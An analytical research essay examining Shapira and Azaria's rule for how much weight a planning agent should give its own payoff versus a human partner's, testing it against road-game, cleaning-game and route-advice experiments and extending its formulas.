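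These inputs are back-calculated from the reported weight, and they don't fit very well with Shapira and Azaria's description of the human model as more accurate in the other test game, in which the two players clean up dirt on a grid. That model predicted between 81% and 87% of moves correctly on held-out data, so an accuracy of 85% in the road game would make the two models about equally accurate. The road game's true µ may have been lower, in which case the new rule would call for a weight below 0.13 unless ρ was lower too.

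With µ = 0.85 and ρ = 0.74, the three formulas give the following returns, as a percentage of the way from L to H:

| Weight on own payoff (w) | Accuracy stays fixed | Accuracy halves by w = 1 | Accuracy falls to zero by w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.13 | 75.4% | 74.7% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 79.5% | 68.9% | 58.3% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Best weight | 1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

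In the middle column, which uses the 2022 rule, a weight of 0.13 beats complete altruism by less than one percentage point and complete selfishness by 32 points. An agent that accepts the rule therefore has a strong reason not to be very selfish, but hardly any reason to prefer 0.13 to zero.

Giving the agent's own payoff zero weight worked very badly in the actual game. When Shapira and Azaria tried an agent that considered only the person's payoff, it pulled over and stayed there, losing a point per step because it never reached its destination. According to the formula, this agent should have got 74% of the way from L to H. A small weight on its own payoff was enough to get it moving again, which is a better reason for choosing 0.13 than the formula provides.

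### Why a person's surprises might help

In all three formulas, the human model's errors reduce the return from selfishness but not the return from serving the person. Shapira and Azaria justify this by pointing out that people pursue their own goals. Suppose the human model predicts that a driver will respond to the agent's plan in a way that earns her 20 points. If she does something else, she has probably found something better, so she is likely to end up with at least 20. An agent that maximises her payoff should therefore achieve at least the payoff it expected for her.

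A selfish agent has no such protection, because what is better for the person may be much worse for the agent. The optimizer's curse also applies, because the agent tends to choose plans where its model of the person is wrong in the agent's favour. Azaria similarly says that agents may overestimate their returns if they optimise against a fixed human model without allowing for people's reactions. People may also return favours, or take revenge on a selfish agent even when doing so leaves them worse off.

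Some recent evidence suggests that optimising against a model of a person can work when the aim is to help the person. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 21,263 guesses by volunteers about whether a short text came from a person or an AI. Each text came with a list of features to look for. The researchers trained a simulator to predict the guesses, then trained a language model to write lists that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer. Given two lists for the same text, the simulator identified the more helpful one only about 64% of the time. Yet in a randomised experiment with new participants, people who saw the optimised lists were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for lists from the untrained model. People who saw lists optimised for what people said they preferred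 were right at most 55.2% of the time.

So a mediocre model of a person can remain useful under optimisation when the agent and the person have the same goal. The experiment had no selfish agent for comparison, though, and training included a KL penalty that limited how much the language model could change. Participants also made only one quick judgement per text, so they had little opportunity to adapt to the system.

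Whether surprises help depends on what the human model predicted. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples in which an agent expects a person to play perfectly. In a competitive game, the agent expects 3 points, the person makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In a game where both players receive the same score, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8, the person makes a mistake, and both get 1. If the model predicts perfect play, a surprise can't improve the person's payoff from a given plan and will often reduce it. A model trained on ordinary people's behaviour includes their usual mistakes, so a real person may do better or worse than it predicts.

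Carroll and colleagues also tested agents in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup and share one score. In a study with 60 people, agents trained with a learned human model did better than agents trained only with other agents in three of five kitchens, and about as well in the other two. But in simulation, they scored lower than an agent trained with the same simulated person it was later tested with, because their human model contained errors. They lost these points even though they were maximising the person's payoff, which was also their own.

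This exposes a contradiction in the formulas. If the two payoffs are identical, the agent should behave the same way and earn the same return whatever the weight, because w × payoff + (1 − w) × payoff is the same for every w. But with ρ = 1 and µ = 0.85, the 2022 formula puts the agent's return at H when w = 0 and only 42.5% of the way to H when w = 1. This happens because the formula leaves out any damage from the human model's errors when the agent is serving the person. A more careful version would reduce both parts of the return, but reduce the altruistic part less. That would weaken the case for altruism, most of all when ρ is high.

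People may also adapt in ways that help them and hurt the agent. Azaria imagines a self-driving car that stops on a highway whenever it predicts that someone is about to cross. People may then be tempted to cross highways, and children may enjoy making the car stop. This fits the argument that people will depart from the old predictions to pursue their own goals, but the car makes no progress. A correlation measured in earlier games won't reveal this problem if nobody had yet learned to exploit the agent.

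### Accuracy as a share of return

The formulas also assume that a selfish agent whose human model predicts 85% of moves correctly will score 85% of the way from L to H. A version of the road game with only one decision shows when that could be true. Whoever crosses first gets 24 points and the other gets 22, but a collision leaves each with −100. If the agent gives way, it gets 22. If it pushes ahead, it gets 24 if the person gives way and −100 if she doesn't. Pushing ahead is therefore better only if the probability that she gives way is above 122/124, or 98.4%.

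This is the fixed-accuracy formula with H = 24 and L = −100. Here ρ is 98.4%, which is how far giving way gets the agent from L to H, and µ is the chance that the human model is right about this one move. Its accuracy on other moves is irrelevant. If one move in ten decides who goes first, a human model that is right about only half of those moves but all the others is still 95% accurate. An agent that relied on it to push ahead would crash half the time.

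Researchers in robotics and control have known about this gap between accuracy and performance for some time. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that better one-step predictions do not always come with better control. A model can be accurate overall but wrong in the few situations that matter for a task, or inaccurate overall but right in those situations.

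*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) compares prediction error with planning success for models that predict what happens next in simulated physical tasks. In a block-pushing task, one extra round of training cut the one-step error by 32% and raised the planner's success rate from 90% to 94.4%. Four more rounds kept reducing the error, but across the 15 models saved after the first round or later, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. In a navigation task, cutting the error by 93% brought no measurable improvement in success. The tests couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, and they involved no people. Still, the results suggest that accuracy can matter a good deal up to some level and very little beyond it, which a straight line from L to H can't represent.

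With models of people, the most realistic model can even be the worst one to train against. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained simulated robots against eight models of human drivers and six models of people handing over an object, then tested each robot against models fitted to separate human data. One of their measures of realism compared features such as speed and acceleration with those of real people. For driving, the most realistic model by this measure was also the best to train against, although it had a crash rate of 63%. For handovers, the most realistic model by the same kind of measure was the worst to train against. These measures compare whole patterns of movement rather than single predictions, so they don't test µ directly. But the results make it hard to believe that any general measure of a human model's realism can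 be used in place of the return an agent will get from it.

The bottom of the scale is also wrong. In the cleaning game a player has five possible actions, so a uniformly random guess is right 20% of the time. A human model with zero accuracy would still be informative, because it would reliably rule out one action. If a model's predictions become worthless, its accuracy should fall to roughly the level of random guessing, rather than to zero as it did in the first attempt.

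The correlation ρ is easier to defend as a share of return, but only under narrow conditions. If L is the average return, both players' payoffs have the same average, spread and maximum, and the relationship between them is linear, then an agent that gets the person her maximum can expect L + ρ(H − L) for itself. The road game is symmetric, so the two players' payoffs may roughly match in average, spread and maximum. Linearity is more doubtful, because the agent would be extrapolating from ordinary games to the best one possible for her.

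Even with better measures of µ and ρ, the formulas would misdescribe what a weight does. The agent chooses a single plan, but the formulas treat an agent with w = 0.13 as if it earned 13% of a selfish agent's return and 87% of an altruistic one's. In the one-decision road game, when the human model is certain the person will give way, the agent pushes ahead if w is above 0.5 and gives way if w is below 0.5, so weights of 0.13 and 0.4 lead to the same behaviour. If the person's points were worth ten times as much, the switch would come at about 0.91, but the rule would still give the same weight because the correlation would be unchanged.

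A designer could skip the formula and try several weights in simulation. Shapira and Azaria mention an earlier advice-giving agent whose designers chose its weight by simulating how people would respond. But if the simulation uses the same human model that the agent plans with, it will overrate selfish plans for the reasons already given. Azaria suggests training several human models and having the agent assume whichever predicted move is worst for it, or a middling one if the two players' payoffs are highly correlated. This would reduce the overestimation directly, so the agent would need less altruism to compensate.

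## Did the rule work with real people?

In both games that Shapira and Azaria tested with people, the agent that used their rule earned more for itself than a selfish agent did. Its advantage was large on the single-track road and small in the cleaning game. The road experiment also gives direct evidence that a human model becomes less accurate when an agent uses it to plan selfishly. In this section, a human model's accuracy means its calibration, or how close its predicted score for an agent is to the agent's actual score. However, Shapira and Azaria tested too few weights to show that the formula finds the best one, and people's reactions to the agents may explain part of the results.

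### The road game

*A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* describes the road experiment, and the 2022 paper reprints most of its scores. The researchers recruited 470 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 446 finished. Each person played one game against one of eight agents, on a road six squares long.

Four of the agents followed fixed rules. One always advanced, one advanced but gave way when there was a risk of collision, one advanced unless the person was already in its way, and one moved at random. The human model was built from games against these four and is little more than a table of counts. For each position of the two players, it records how often people made each move, then adds one to every count so that no legal move has a probability of zero. For example, if two people reached a position where they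 could advance, stay or pull over, and both advanced, the model would give advancing a 60% chance. A fuller version of the model also includes both players' previous positions, which show who was moving.

The other four agents were planners, which calculated the best plan assuming the human model was right. Two were selfish, one for each version of the model. The other two used the fuller model with weights of 0.5 and 0.13 on their own payoff. The agent with w = 0.13 averaged 15.87 points, compared with −2.35 for w = 0.5 and −5.33 for the selfish planner with the same model. It was the only agent with a positive average. The people who played against it averaged 17.12, while those who played against the selfish planner averaged −6.03. With w = 0, the agent steps aside and loses points forever, as the previous section described.

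Most of these differences probably come from collisions. If each player scores about 23 points in a game without a crash and about −103 in a game with one, the agent with w = 0.13 crashed in roughly 6% of its games and the selfish planner in 22%. The 446 players averaged about 56 per agent, so the gap between the two agents may reflect a difference of only nine or ten crashes. On those assumptions, the 21-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points. The weighted agent was very probably better, but it's hard to say by how much.

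The scores don't follow the curve that the formula predicts. With the inputs from the previous section, less than a fifth of the loss between w = 0.13 and w = 1 should come before w = 0.5. In the experiment, 86% of it did. Chance could explain some of that mismatch, but the pattern looks more like the sudden switch in the one-decision version of the game at w = 0.5, where an agent doesn't care who goes first. A weight of 0.3 might have worked just as well as 0.13, but the researchers tried only four weights, counting zero, and 0.3 wasn't one of them.

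### What the planners expected

The researchers also used the human model to predict how well each agent would do. The table below gives the actual and predicted scores. The differences are recalculated because two of the printed ones are slightly off (10.6 should be 10.06, and 20.02 should be 19.80). A negative difference means the agent did worse than predicted.

| Agent | Actual score | Predicted by simple model | Difference | Predicted by fuller model | Difference |
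|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to avoid a collision | −2.29 | −4.86 | +2.57 | −14.41 | +12.12 |
| Always advances | −16.27 | 1.14 | −17.41 | −6.21 | −10.06 |
| Advances unless blocked | −60.97 | −47.81 | −13.16 | −56.47 | −4.50 |
| Selfish, planned on simple model | −6.34 | 13.63 | −19.97 | 0.51 | −6.85 |
| Selfish, planned on fuller model | −5.33 | | | 14.47 | −19.80 |
| w = 0.5, planned on fuller model | −2.35 | | | 12.34 | −14.69 |
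| w = 0.13, planned on fuller model | 15.87 | | | 7.55 | +8.32 |

Each selfish planner fell about 20 points short of what its own model had predicted. The fuller model's predictions for the four agents that didn't use it to plan were off by 8.4 points on average, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Three of those four had supplied the model's data, which should have made them easier to predict.

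The best evidence of accuracy decay is the fourth row, because it compares two predictions for the same agent in the same games. The agent planned using the simple model, which overestimated its score by 19.97 points. The fuller model, which it didn't use for planning, overestimated the score by 6.85. Both models came from the same data, so if the agent had done badly mainly because people resented its selfishness, both should have missed by similar amounts. It seems more likely that the planner picked a plan that exploited the simple model's mistakes (the optimizer's curse), and that the fuller model didn't share all of them. The fuller model could also be better in general, but it was much worse at predicting the agent that gives way.

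Among the three agents that planned on the fuller model, the model's overestimate of the score shrank as the weight fell, and at w = 0.13 it became an underestimate. The model predicted that lowering the weight from 1 to 0.13 would lower the agent's score by 6.92 points, but with real people the score rose by 21.20. This fits the claim that when people act in ways the model didn't predict, they help an agent that is trying to help them. The results don't measure k, the fraction of its accuracy that the human model loses under full selfishness, because k is about the share of moves predicted correctly and the table only has scores.

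A designer who chose among these weights by simulating games with the same human model would have picked w = 1, the worst of the three.

### Was it just caution?

An agent that puts less weight on its own payoff has less reason to rush, but not every cautious agent did as well on the road. One that followed a simple rule for giving way averaged −2.29, almost the same as the planner with w = 0.5. If one player always advances and the other gives way in time, neither can do better by changing strategy, but most people followed neither strategy. A cautious agent therefore still has to predict what the person will do.

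Caution helped much more in a similar game. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, had people control a pedestrian or a vehicle approaching the same crossing. Both players start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. The first to cross gets another 50, and a collision leaves the vehicle with −100 and the pedestrian with −150. The researchers gave a language model four different prompts and, for each prompt, trained a small, fast network to copy the model's decisions. Then 24 people each played 72 games against the four networks, believing they were mostly playing one another.

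The most successful prompt described three features of good crossings between people: it becomes clear early who will go first, one side yields while the other goes, and the side with the better starting position usually goes first. The agent with this prompt earned about 2.5 times as much for itself as one given only the rules of the game, and the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high. But it earned only 11% more for itself than an agent whose prompt prioritised avoiding collisions over crossing first. An agent could therefore get most of the improvement without considering the other player's payoff.

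Yang and colleagues also trained two agents by reinforcement learning, one rewarded only for its own score and one also rewarded for the joint payoff, predictability and complementary behaviour. Late in training, the estimated chance of a collision was about 15% for the first agent and 5% for the second, and the second also earned more for itself. This resembles the road result, but these agents played only against other programs. The second agent's reward also penalised likely collisions twice as heavily, so the joint payoff may not explain its better results.

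### The cleaning game

The second experiment lets the person react in many more ways. Two players move around a 10 × 10 grid with five pieces of dirt. Each starts with 50 points and loses 5 for every move or 1 for staying still. Cleaning earns nothing until all the dirt is gone, and then both players get 100, whoever cleaned it. Each would therefore like the other to clean, but if neither does, both keep losing points.

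Shapira and Azaria recruited 412 people, who each played once on one of three boards. As in the road experiment, people first played against agents with fixed rules, and their moves supplied the data for the human model, this time a neural network. Two agents then learned the game by playing against that model. One was selfish, and the other used weights from the 2022 formula, which were 0.419, 0.74 and 0.615 for the three boards. These weights are much higher than in the road experiment because the two players' payoffs were less correlated.

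The scores below are averages over the three boards and appear to be in hundreds of points. People rated how collaborative the agent was on a scale of 1 to 7, and the last column shows the number of turns per game on which the person stayed still.

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Collaborative | Person's idle turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted learner | 1.19 | 0.64 | 3.76 | 1.2 |
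| Never moves | 1.11 | 0.11 | 2.42 | 9.1 |
| Selfish learner | 1.10 | 0.11 | 2.95 | 8.8 |
| Shortest route to all the dirt | 0.83 | 0.86 | 5.26 | 2.6 |
| Goes to nearest dirt | 0.69 | 0.78 | 4.81 | 3.1 |
| Goes to farthest dirt it can reach first | 0.50 | 0.53 | 3.41 | 2.3 |
| Moves at random | 0.24 | 0.26 | 3.08 | 4.9 |

The selfish learner scored almost exactly the same as the agent that never moves, and people scored about the same with either one as a partner. The selfish learner had presumably learned to leave nearly all the work to the person. The weighted learner scored 9 points more than the selfish one, which is statistically significant (p < 0.01) but less than the penalty for two moves. People scored about 53 points more with the weighted learner than with the selfish one.

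Each board had only one weighted agent, so the experiment can't show whether a weight of 0.419 was better on the first board than 0.3 or 0.6. It also had no agent that valued both payoffs equally. People were happiest with the weighted agent on the first board, where its weight was lowest, and least happy on the second, where it was highest, but the boards also differed in layout, which may explain the difference.

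### Do people repay a generous agent?

Shapira and Azaria suggest that people return favours and take revenge. If so, a weighted agent could outperform a selfish one even with a perfectly accurate model of how people behaved in earlier games.

The ratings in the road game seem to support this. People gave the agent with w = 0.13 an average of 5.14 out of 7 for generosity and 3.30 for aggression, while the selfish planner got 4.20 and 4.82. But they gave these ratings after the game, when they knew whether they had crashed. Revenge also makes little sense in this game, because people play only once and lose 100 points if they cause a collision. And the planner with w = 0.5, which weighted the person's payoff equally with its own, got a lower generosity rating than the selfish planner.

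In the cleaning game, a person who refuses to help loses only 1 point per turn. People stayed still for 8.8 turns per game with the selfish learner but only 1.2 with the weighted one. The agent also lost at least a point on each of those turns, so the difference in idling could account for about 7.6 of the weighted agent's 9-point advantage. People's reactions may therefore explain much more of the result here than on the road.

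People may have idled for reasons other than revenge. Games against selfish agents lasted longer, so people had more turns on which to idle. Judging from the payoffs, they idled on about 7% of their turns with the weighted learner and 25% with the selfish one, a smaller ratio than in the raw counts. They also idled on about 17% of their turns with the agent that took the shortest route to all the dirt, although they rated it by far the most collaborative. If they were simply repaying generosity, they should have idled least with that agent. Shapira and Azaria think people noticed that it would finish the job without them. By the same arithmetic, the weighted learner apparently made only about three moves per game, so people couldn't leave the work to it.

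Other experiments also give reasons to doubt that people reliably repay machines. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. In one game, the first player can take 30 points for each player or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself and none for the first player. Another was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Across the two games, Americans cooperated significantly less with an AI than with a person. They felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.

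*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a review of many such comparisons, also found that people behave less prosocially towards artificial agents than towards other people. This is relevant to both of Shapira and Azaria's games, since people rated every agent above 5 out of 7 for seeming like a computer.

The result can be different when people can talk to the machine. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 234 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated with a chatbot in 49% of rounds without conversation and 84% when they could chat before the first round. With chat before every round, they cooperated at least as much with the chatbot as with another person. But the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move,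 while the most common one against the chatbot was to cooperate whatever it did. The chatbot rarely defected first, so the data can't fully separate the two strategies. Participants who threatened to punish a defection carried out the threat only about half the time when a defection occurred.

So a designer shouldn't count on people to reward an agent for its generosity, though they may still respond to its actions for other reasons. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) distinguishes responding to a partner's actions from feeling obliged to return a favour. For example, a driver may let a hesitant car pass just to avoid a crash.

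### Finding the weight by simulation

An earlier agent that gave people advice provides better evidence that an intermediate weight can be best. In *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, Azaria, Gal and colleagues (2016) had people choose one of four routes to work each day for about 25 days. Drivers wanted a short journey, while the agent was designed to minimise fuel use. It used the day's traffic conditions to recommend the route with the lowest weighted sum of journey time and fuel use.

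To choose the weight, the researchers fitted a model of drivers to 2,250 choices by 90 people. In the model, drivers remember how well each route and the agent's advice have worked out, and recent journeys count most. The researchers then simulated 10,000 drivers at each of 101 weights. The lowest fuel use came at w = 0.58. A second model of drivers, which fits their behaviour to a simpler learning rule, led to a weight of 0.29. With real people, the results were:

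| Weight on fuel (w) | Average fuel use (litres) | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.44 | 63.6% |
| 0.29 | 5.76 | 70.8% |
| 0.58 | 5.08 | 52.6% |
| 1 | 5.88 | 31.0% |

Drivers who received no advice used 6.20 litres. With w = 1, the agent recommended the most economical route every time, but people followed its advice less than a third of the time. Over 25 days they could learn that its advice made their journeys longer, which was enough reason to ignore it even if they didn't resent the agent. They could hardly learn this in a single game on the road.

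Choosing the weight in simulation worked here because the weight corrected for a flaw in the agent's rule. The rule counted only the current day's costs and ignored the effect of bad advice on drivers' future trust. Giving some weight to the driver's time partly made up for this. A road-game planner already accounts for the person's predicted reactions, so giving weight to the person's interests doesn't improve its own results in simulation. Trying 101 weights for a simple rule also puts much less optimisation pressure on the human model than searching through every possible plan.

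Azaria and colleagues compared this agent with selfish planners that did look ahead. In the route task, consumption was 5.08 litres with the weighted agent and 5.35 with such a planner. In a second task, drivers set a car's climate control to a power level from 1 to 10. The average level was 3.95 with the weighted agent and 4.36 with the planner. The researchers suggest that the planner may have relied too heavily on a noisy model of human behaviour.

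The evidence for that explanation is mixed. To make the climate task solvable, the planner had to use a simpler model of people that fitted the data less well. In the route task, the selfish planner did 0.44 litres better than the 5.79 predicted in simulation, and the weighted agent did 0.44 litres better than its predicted 5.52. Unlike on the road, selfish planning didn't make the human model overoptimistic. But this planner looked ahead only crudely, by assuming that its own future advice would be random, so it may not have optimised hard enough against the model to expose its errors.

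### Alternatives to weighting

Azaria's 2022 paper lists six other ways to deal with people who adapt, and the two games suggest how a few of them might work. The simplest is for the agent to follow an obvious rule, as a train does, and let people adapt to it. In the road game, the agent that always advanced did this. People rated it among the most predictable agents, but it still averaged −16.27. People may need more than one game to learn to keep out of its way, and Azaria considers the approach unacceptable for a car that might hit a child.

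Another option is to add randomness to the human model, so that the agent can't rely on a single predicted move. The road game's model already gave every legal move some probability, and the selfish planners still expected about 20 points too many. More randomness might have helped, but it wouldn't have captured how people change their behaviour in response to the agent.

An agent could also alternate between serving itself and serving the person, and signal whose turn it is. Azaria expects people to accept this as fair. Alternating would suit long interactions better than a road game that ends after a few moves. During the person's turn, the agent would still need to give its own payoff some weight to avoid a disaster like the one at w = 0.

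Two further proposals are meant to improve the human model. One is to let people play against the new agent, retrain the model on those games and repeat. This would have given the road-game planners data on the situations their own plans created, although Azaria warns that both sides could end up selfish. The other is to split the model into one part that represents the person's goals and another that turns them into moves. The part that represents goals needs data from people, but the part that chooses moves can also train in simulation alongside the agent, so it can learn how someone with those goals would adapt.

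The last proposal, planning against several human models at once, most directly addresses the error in the fourth row of the road-game table. The selfish plan was worth 13.63 points on the simple model but only 0.51 on the fuller one. A planner that tested its plan on both models could have detected the risk before anyone played against it, without giving any weight to the person's payoff.

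## How much does the best weight move when the assumptions change?

The case for the weight of 0.13 that Shapira and Azaria used in the road game depends heavily on the assumptions. If the human model's accuracy (again, the share of a person's next moves that it predicts correctly) falls at a different rate or in a different pattern, the best weight can be anywhere from 0.03 to 1. If serving the person can also go wrong, the best weight may be near 0.5. The accuracy at which an agent should stop becoming more selfish changes much less, and is roughly 80% for this game.

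The calculations in this section extend Shapira and Azaria's formula and don't appear in their papers. The calculations use the back-calculated inputs for the road game, which are an initial accuracy µ of 0.85 and a payoff correlation ρ of 0.74. Returns are again percentages of the way from L to H.

### How fast accuracy falls

If the human model has lost a fraction k of its accuracy by the time the agent is fully selfish, the return can be written as

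f = ρ + (µ − ρ)w − kµw².

The second term is what the agent would gain from selfishness if the human model stayed accurate, and the third is what it loses because the model becomes less accurate. With these inputs the best weight is about 0.065/k, so halving k doubles the weight until it reaches the maximum of 1.

| k | Accuracy at w = 1 | Best weight | Return at best weight | Return at w = 0.13 |
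|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.06 | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 42.5% | 0.13 | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 0.25 | 63.8% | 0.26 | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| 0.1 | 76.5% | 0.65 | 77.6% | 75.3% |
| 0.05 | 80.8% | 1 | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| 0 | 85.0% | 1 | 85.0% | 75.4% |

The agent should be completely selfish when k is below about 0.065. But a weight of 0.13 is a decent choice over much of the table. It does less than half a percentage point worse than the best weight for any k between 0.25 and 1.

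The loss from a wrong weight is kµ times the square of the error, so it is the same whether the weight is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Larger losses are possible when the weight is too high, because the best weight is so close to zero. With k = 0.5, the weight can be at most 0.13 too low, which loses 0.7 points, but it can be up to 0.87 too high, which loses 32 points.

The loss from a mistake about k also depends on whether the designer guesses too low or too high. A designer who assumes k = 0.1 when it is really 1 will choose a weight of 0.65 and lose 29 points, while one who assumes k = 1 when it is really 0.1 will lose only 3.

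The best weight also depends on the other two inputs, µ and ρ. With k = 0.5, an error of 0.05 in either one moves the weight by 0.05 to 0.06, which is a lot when the weight is only 0.13. If both are off by 0.05 in opposite directions, the weight could come out anywhere between 0.01 and 0.23. Errors of that size are easy to make. A correlation of 0.74 estimated from 80 games has a standard error of about 0.05 even if the scores follow a bell curve, which they won't in a game with occasional crashes.

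In the cleaning game, where the payoffs were less correlated, the assumption about k mattered more. Lowering k from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the formula's weight on the first board from 0.419 to 0.70 and makes complete selfishness the best choice on the other two. The weighted agents' small advantage over the selfish learner is mild evidence against such a low k, although people's idling may explain most of that advantage.

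### The shape of the decline

The number k describes only how much accuracy a fully selfish agent's human model has lost. It doesn't describe how the accuracy fell on the way there. Suppose accuracy always halves by w = 1 but follows the curve µ(1 − wᵖ/2). With p = 1 this is Shapira and Azaria's straight line. With a higher p, accuracy holds up at first and falls mostly near full selfishness, and with a lower p, most of the damage comes early. The best weight is

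w = [2(1 − ρ/µ) / (p + 1)]^(1/p).

| Shape | Accuracy at w = 0.5 | Accuracy at w = 1 | Best weight | Accuracy at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fall (p = 0.5) | 54.9% | 42.5% | 0.03 | 77.7% |
| Straight line (p = 1) | 63.8% | 42.5% | 0.13 | 79.5% |
| Late fall (p = 2) | 74.4% | 42.5% | 0.29 | 81.3% |
| Very late fall (p = 4) | 82.3% | 42.5% | 0.48 | 82.8% |

A developer who tested only a fully selfish agent would get the same result for all four curves. That test gives k, but k is enough to set the weight only if accuracy falls in a straight line.

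The last column varies far less than the weights do. When accuracy falls in a straight line, accuracy at the best weight is halfway between µ and ρ, or 79.5%, for every k that doesn't call for complete selfishness. A designer could therefore raise the weight in small steps, measure accuracy after each one and stop at about 80%, without estimating k. An error of 0.05 in µ or ρ would move this stopping point by only 2.5 percentage points.

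A looser limit holds for any shape. The formula makes the return a weighted average of the current accuracy and ρ, so once accuracy drops below 74%, the agent does worse than if it gave its own payoff no weight. Both limits depend on the formula's weakest assumption, that a percentage point of accuracy is worth a percentage point of return.

The little evidence about the shape is mixed. In the route-choice experiment by Azaria and colleagues, the share of advice that people followed roughly halved between w = 0 and w = 1. At w = 0.58 people followed 52.6% of the advice, which is what a curve with p = 2 gives, while a straight line between the two ends would give 44.7%. The exact match is partly luck, since the experiment recruited only 123 people, and neither curve explains why the share was highest at w = 0.29. The experiment also measured how often people followed advice, which is not the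 same as how predictable they were.

In the driving task, most of the decline in accuracy seems to have come at lower values of w. The human model's overestimate of the agent's score grew by 23 points between w = 0.13 and w = 0.5, but by only 5 points between w = 0.5 and w = 1. That pattern would favour a weight below 0.13, but it would be unwise to apply the curve from one task to another.

### When serving the person also goes wrong

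So far the part of the objective that serves the person has worked perfectly. Now suppose it deteriorates too, so that the agent gets less out of the person's success the more it defers to her. Let j be the fraction of ρ that is gone when the agent defers completely. Then

f = wµ(1 − kw) + (1 − w)ρ(1 − j(1 − w)),

and the best weight is

w = (µ − ρ + 2jρ) / (2kµ + 2jρ).

If both parts lose half their value at their own extremes (k = j = 0.5), this simplifies to µ/(µ + ρ), or 0.53. Even a j of 0.1, with k still at 0.5, doubles the best weight from 0.13 to 0.26. The original case for selfishness depended on µ being 0.11 higher than ρ, and a j of 0.1 adds another 0.15 to that advantage.

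The road game result is evidence against the symmetric formula, in which both parts halve. That formula gives a return of 47% at w = 0.13 and 60% at w = 0.5, but with real people the agent with w = 0.5 scored 18 points lower than the one with w = 0.13. Setting L to the score after a crash, about −103, and H to the score for a clean crossing, about 23, converts the formulas to points. Raising w from 0.13 to 0.5 should then lower the agent's score by 7 points under the original formula and raise it by 16 under the symmetric one. The measured gap has a standard error of about 8 points, so it is compatible with the original formula but not with the symmetric one.

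The original formula does badly at the other end, where w = 0. It predicts a return of 74%, but the agent never finished, because the person at her goal was blocking its way out. The symmetric version predicts 37%, which is closer but still far too high. A smooth curve can't represent a plan that works at w = 0.13 and fails completely at w = 0. Shapira and Azaria tested no weights in between, so the failure could begin anywhere in that gap.

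The symmetric version also does worse when the two players' payoffs are identical and the weight shouldn't matter. With ρ = 1, it gives returns of 50% at w = 0, 42.5% at w = 1 and 69% at w = 0.5, so the agent appears to gain from mixing two identical objectives.

Even so, deference seems to backfire in some settings. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round and a short exchange of messages before each choice. Some played with other people. Others played with language-model agents instructed to be selfish, to help the human partner, or to be fair, which meant balancing their own interest against the common interest with a slight lean towards their own.

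People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other people. Their cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with the helpful agents and a full standard deviation lower with the selfish ones. The helpful agents nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but people broke promises to them more often than to the fair agents. Some people who played with helpful agents expected other participants to cooperate, while others expected them to take advantage.

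If deference harms an agent about half as much as selfishness does (k = 0.5 and j = 0.25), the best weight is 0.39. This is a very rough translation of Wang and colleagues' results, because they measured cooperation rather than ρ, and their agents followed written instructions instead of a numerical weight.

The dip in the route experiment at w = 0 may be a related effect. Azaria and colleagues suggest that drivers found advice that was always in their interest too good to be true. The value of j probably also depends on who the people are. Karpus and colleagues found a difference between American and Japanese participants, so a weight that works in Japan could be too generous in the United States.

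### Which data would reveal the curve

Researchers call a prediction performative if making it can change what happens. The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes the problem using a map from each deployed model to the data that people produce in response, and covers methods for finding models that do well on the data they bring about. In the road game, each weight leads to a different plan, and each plan to different behaviour. The designer can observe that behaviour only at weights that somebody has tried.

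Old data often can't show how a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses the example of a lender that sets interest rates from its predictions of who will default. If the lender always gives the same kind of applicant the same rate, it can't tell whether people defaulted because of their circumstances or because the rate was high. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, no amount of data from such a fixed rule can separate the two causes.

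The cleaning game has this flaw because the weight changed only when the board changed. The data behind the road game's human model have a more basic gap because they came from agents with no weight.

Randomising the rule solves the problem within the range it covers, provided someone records which prediction or weight was used each time. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise moving gradually outside that range. In their simplest model, training a predictor under one rule and using it under another adds an error that grows with the square of the distance between the two rules' predictions.

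A suitable trial for the road game would randomly assign new players to agents with weights of, say, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. The agents would all plan with the same human model. The designer would record the model's prediction before each move, the move itself and both players' final scores. Plotting accuracy against weight would give the decay curve, and the scores would show whether accuracy is worth as much as the formula assumes. Developers of language models do something similar when they try several weights on a reward model.

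The players should be new because regular testers may have learned to make room for the agent. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case of this kind, in which the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. A human model could then look accurate in every trial and fail after release.

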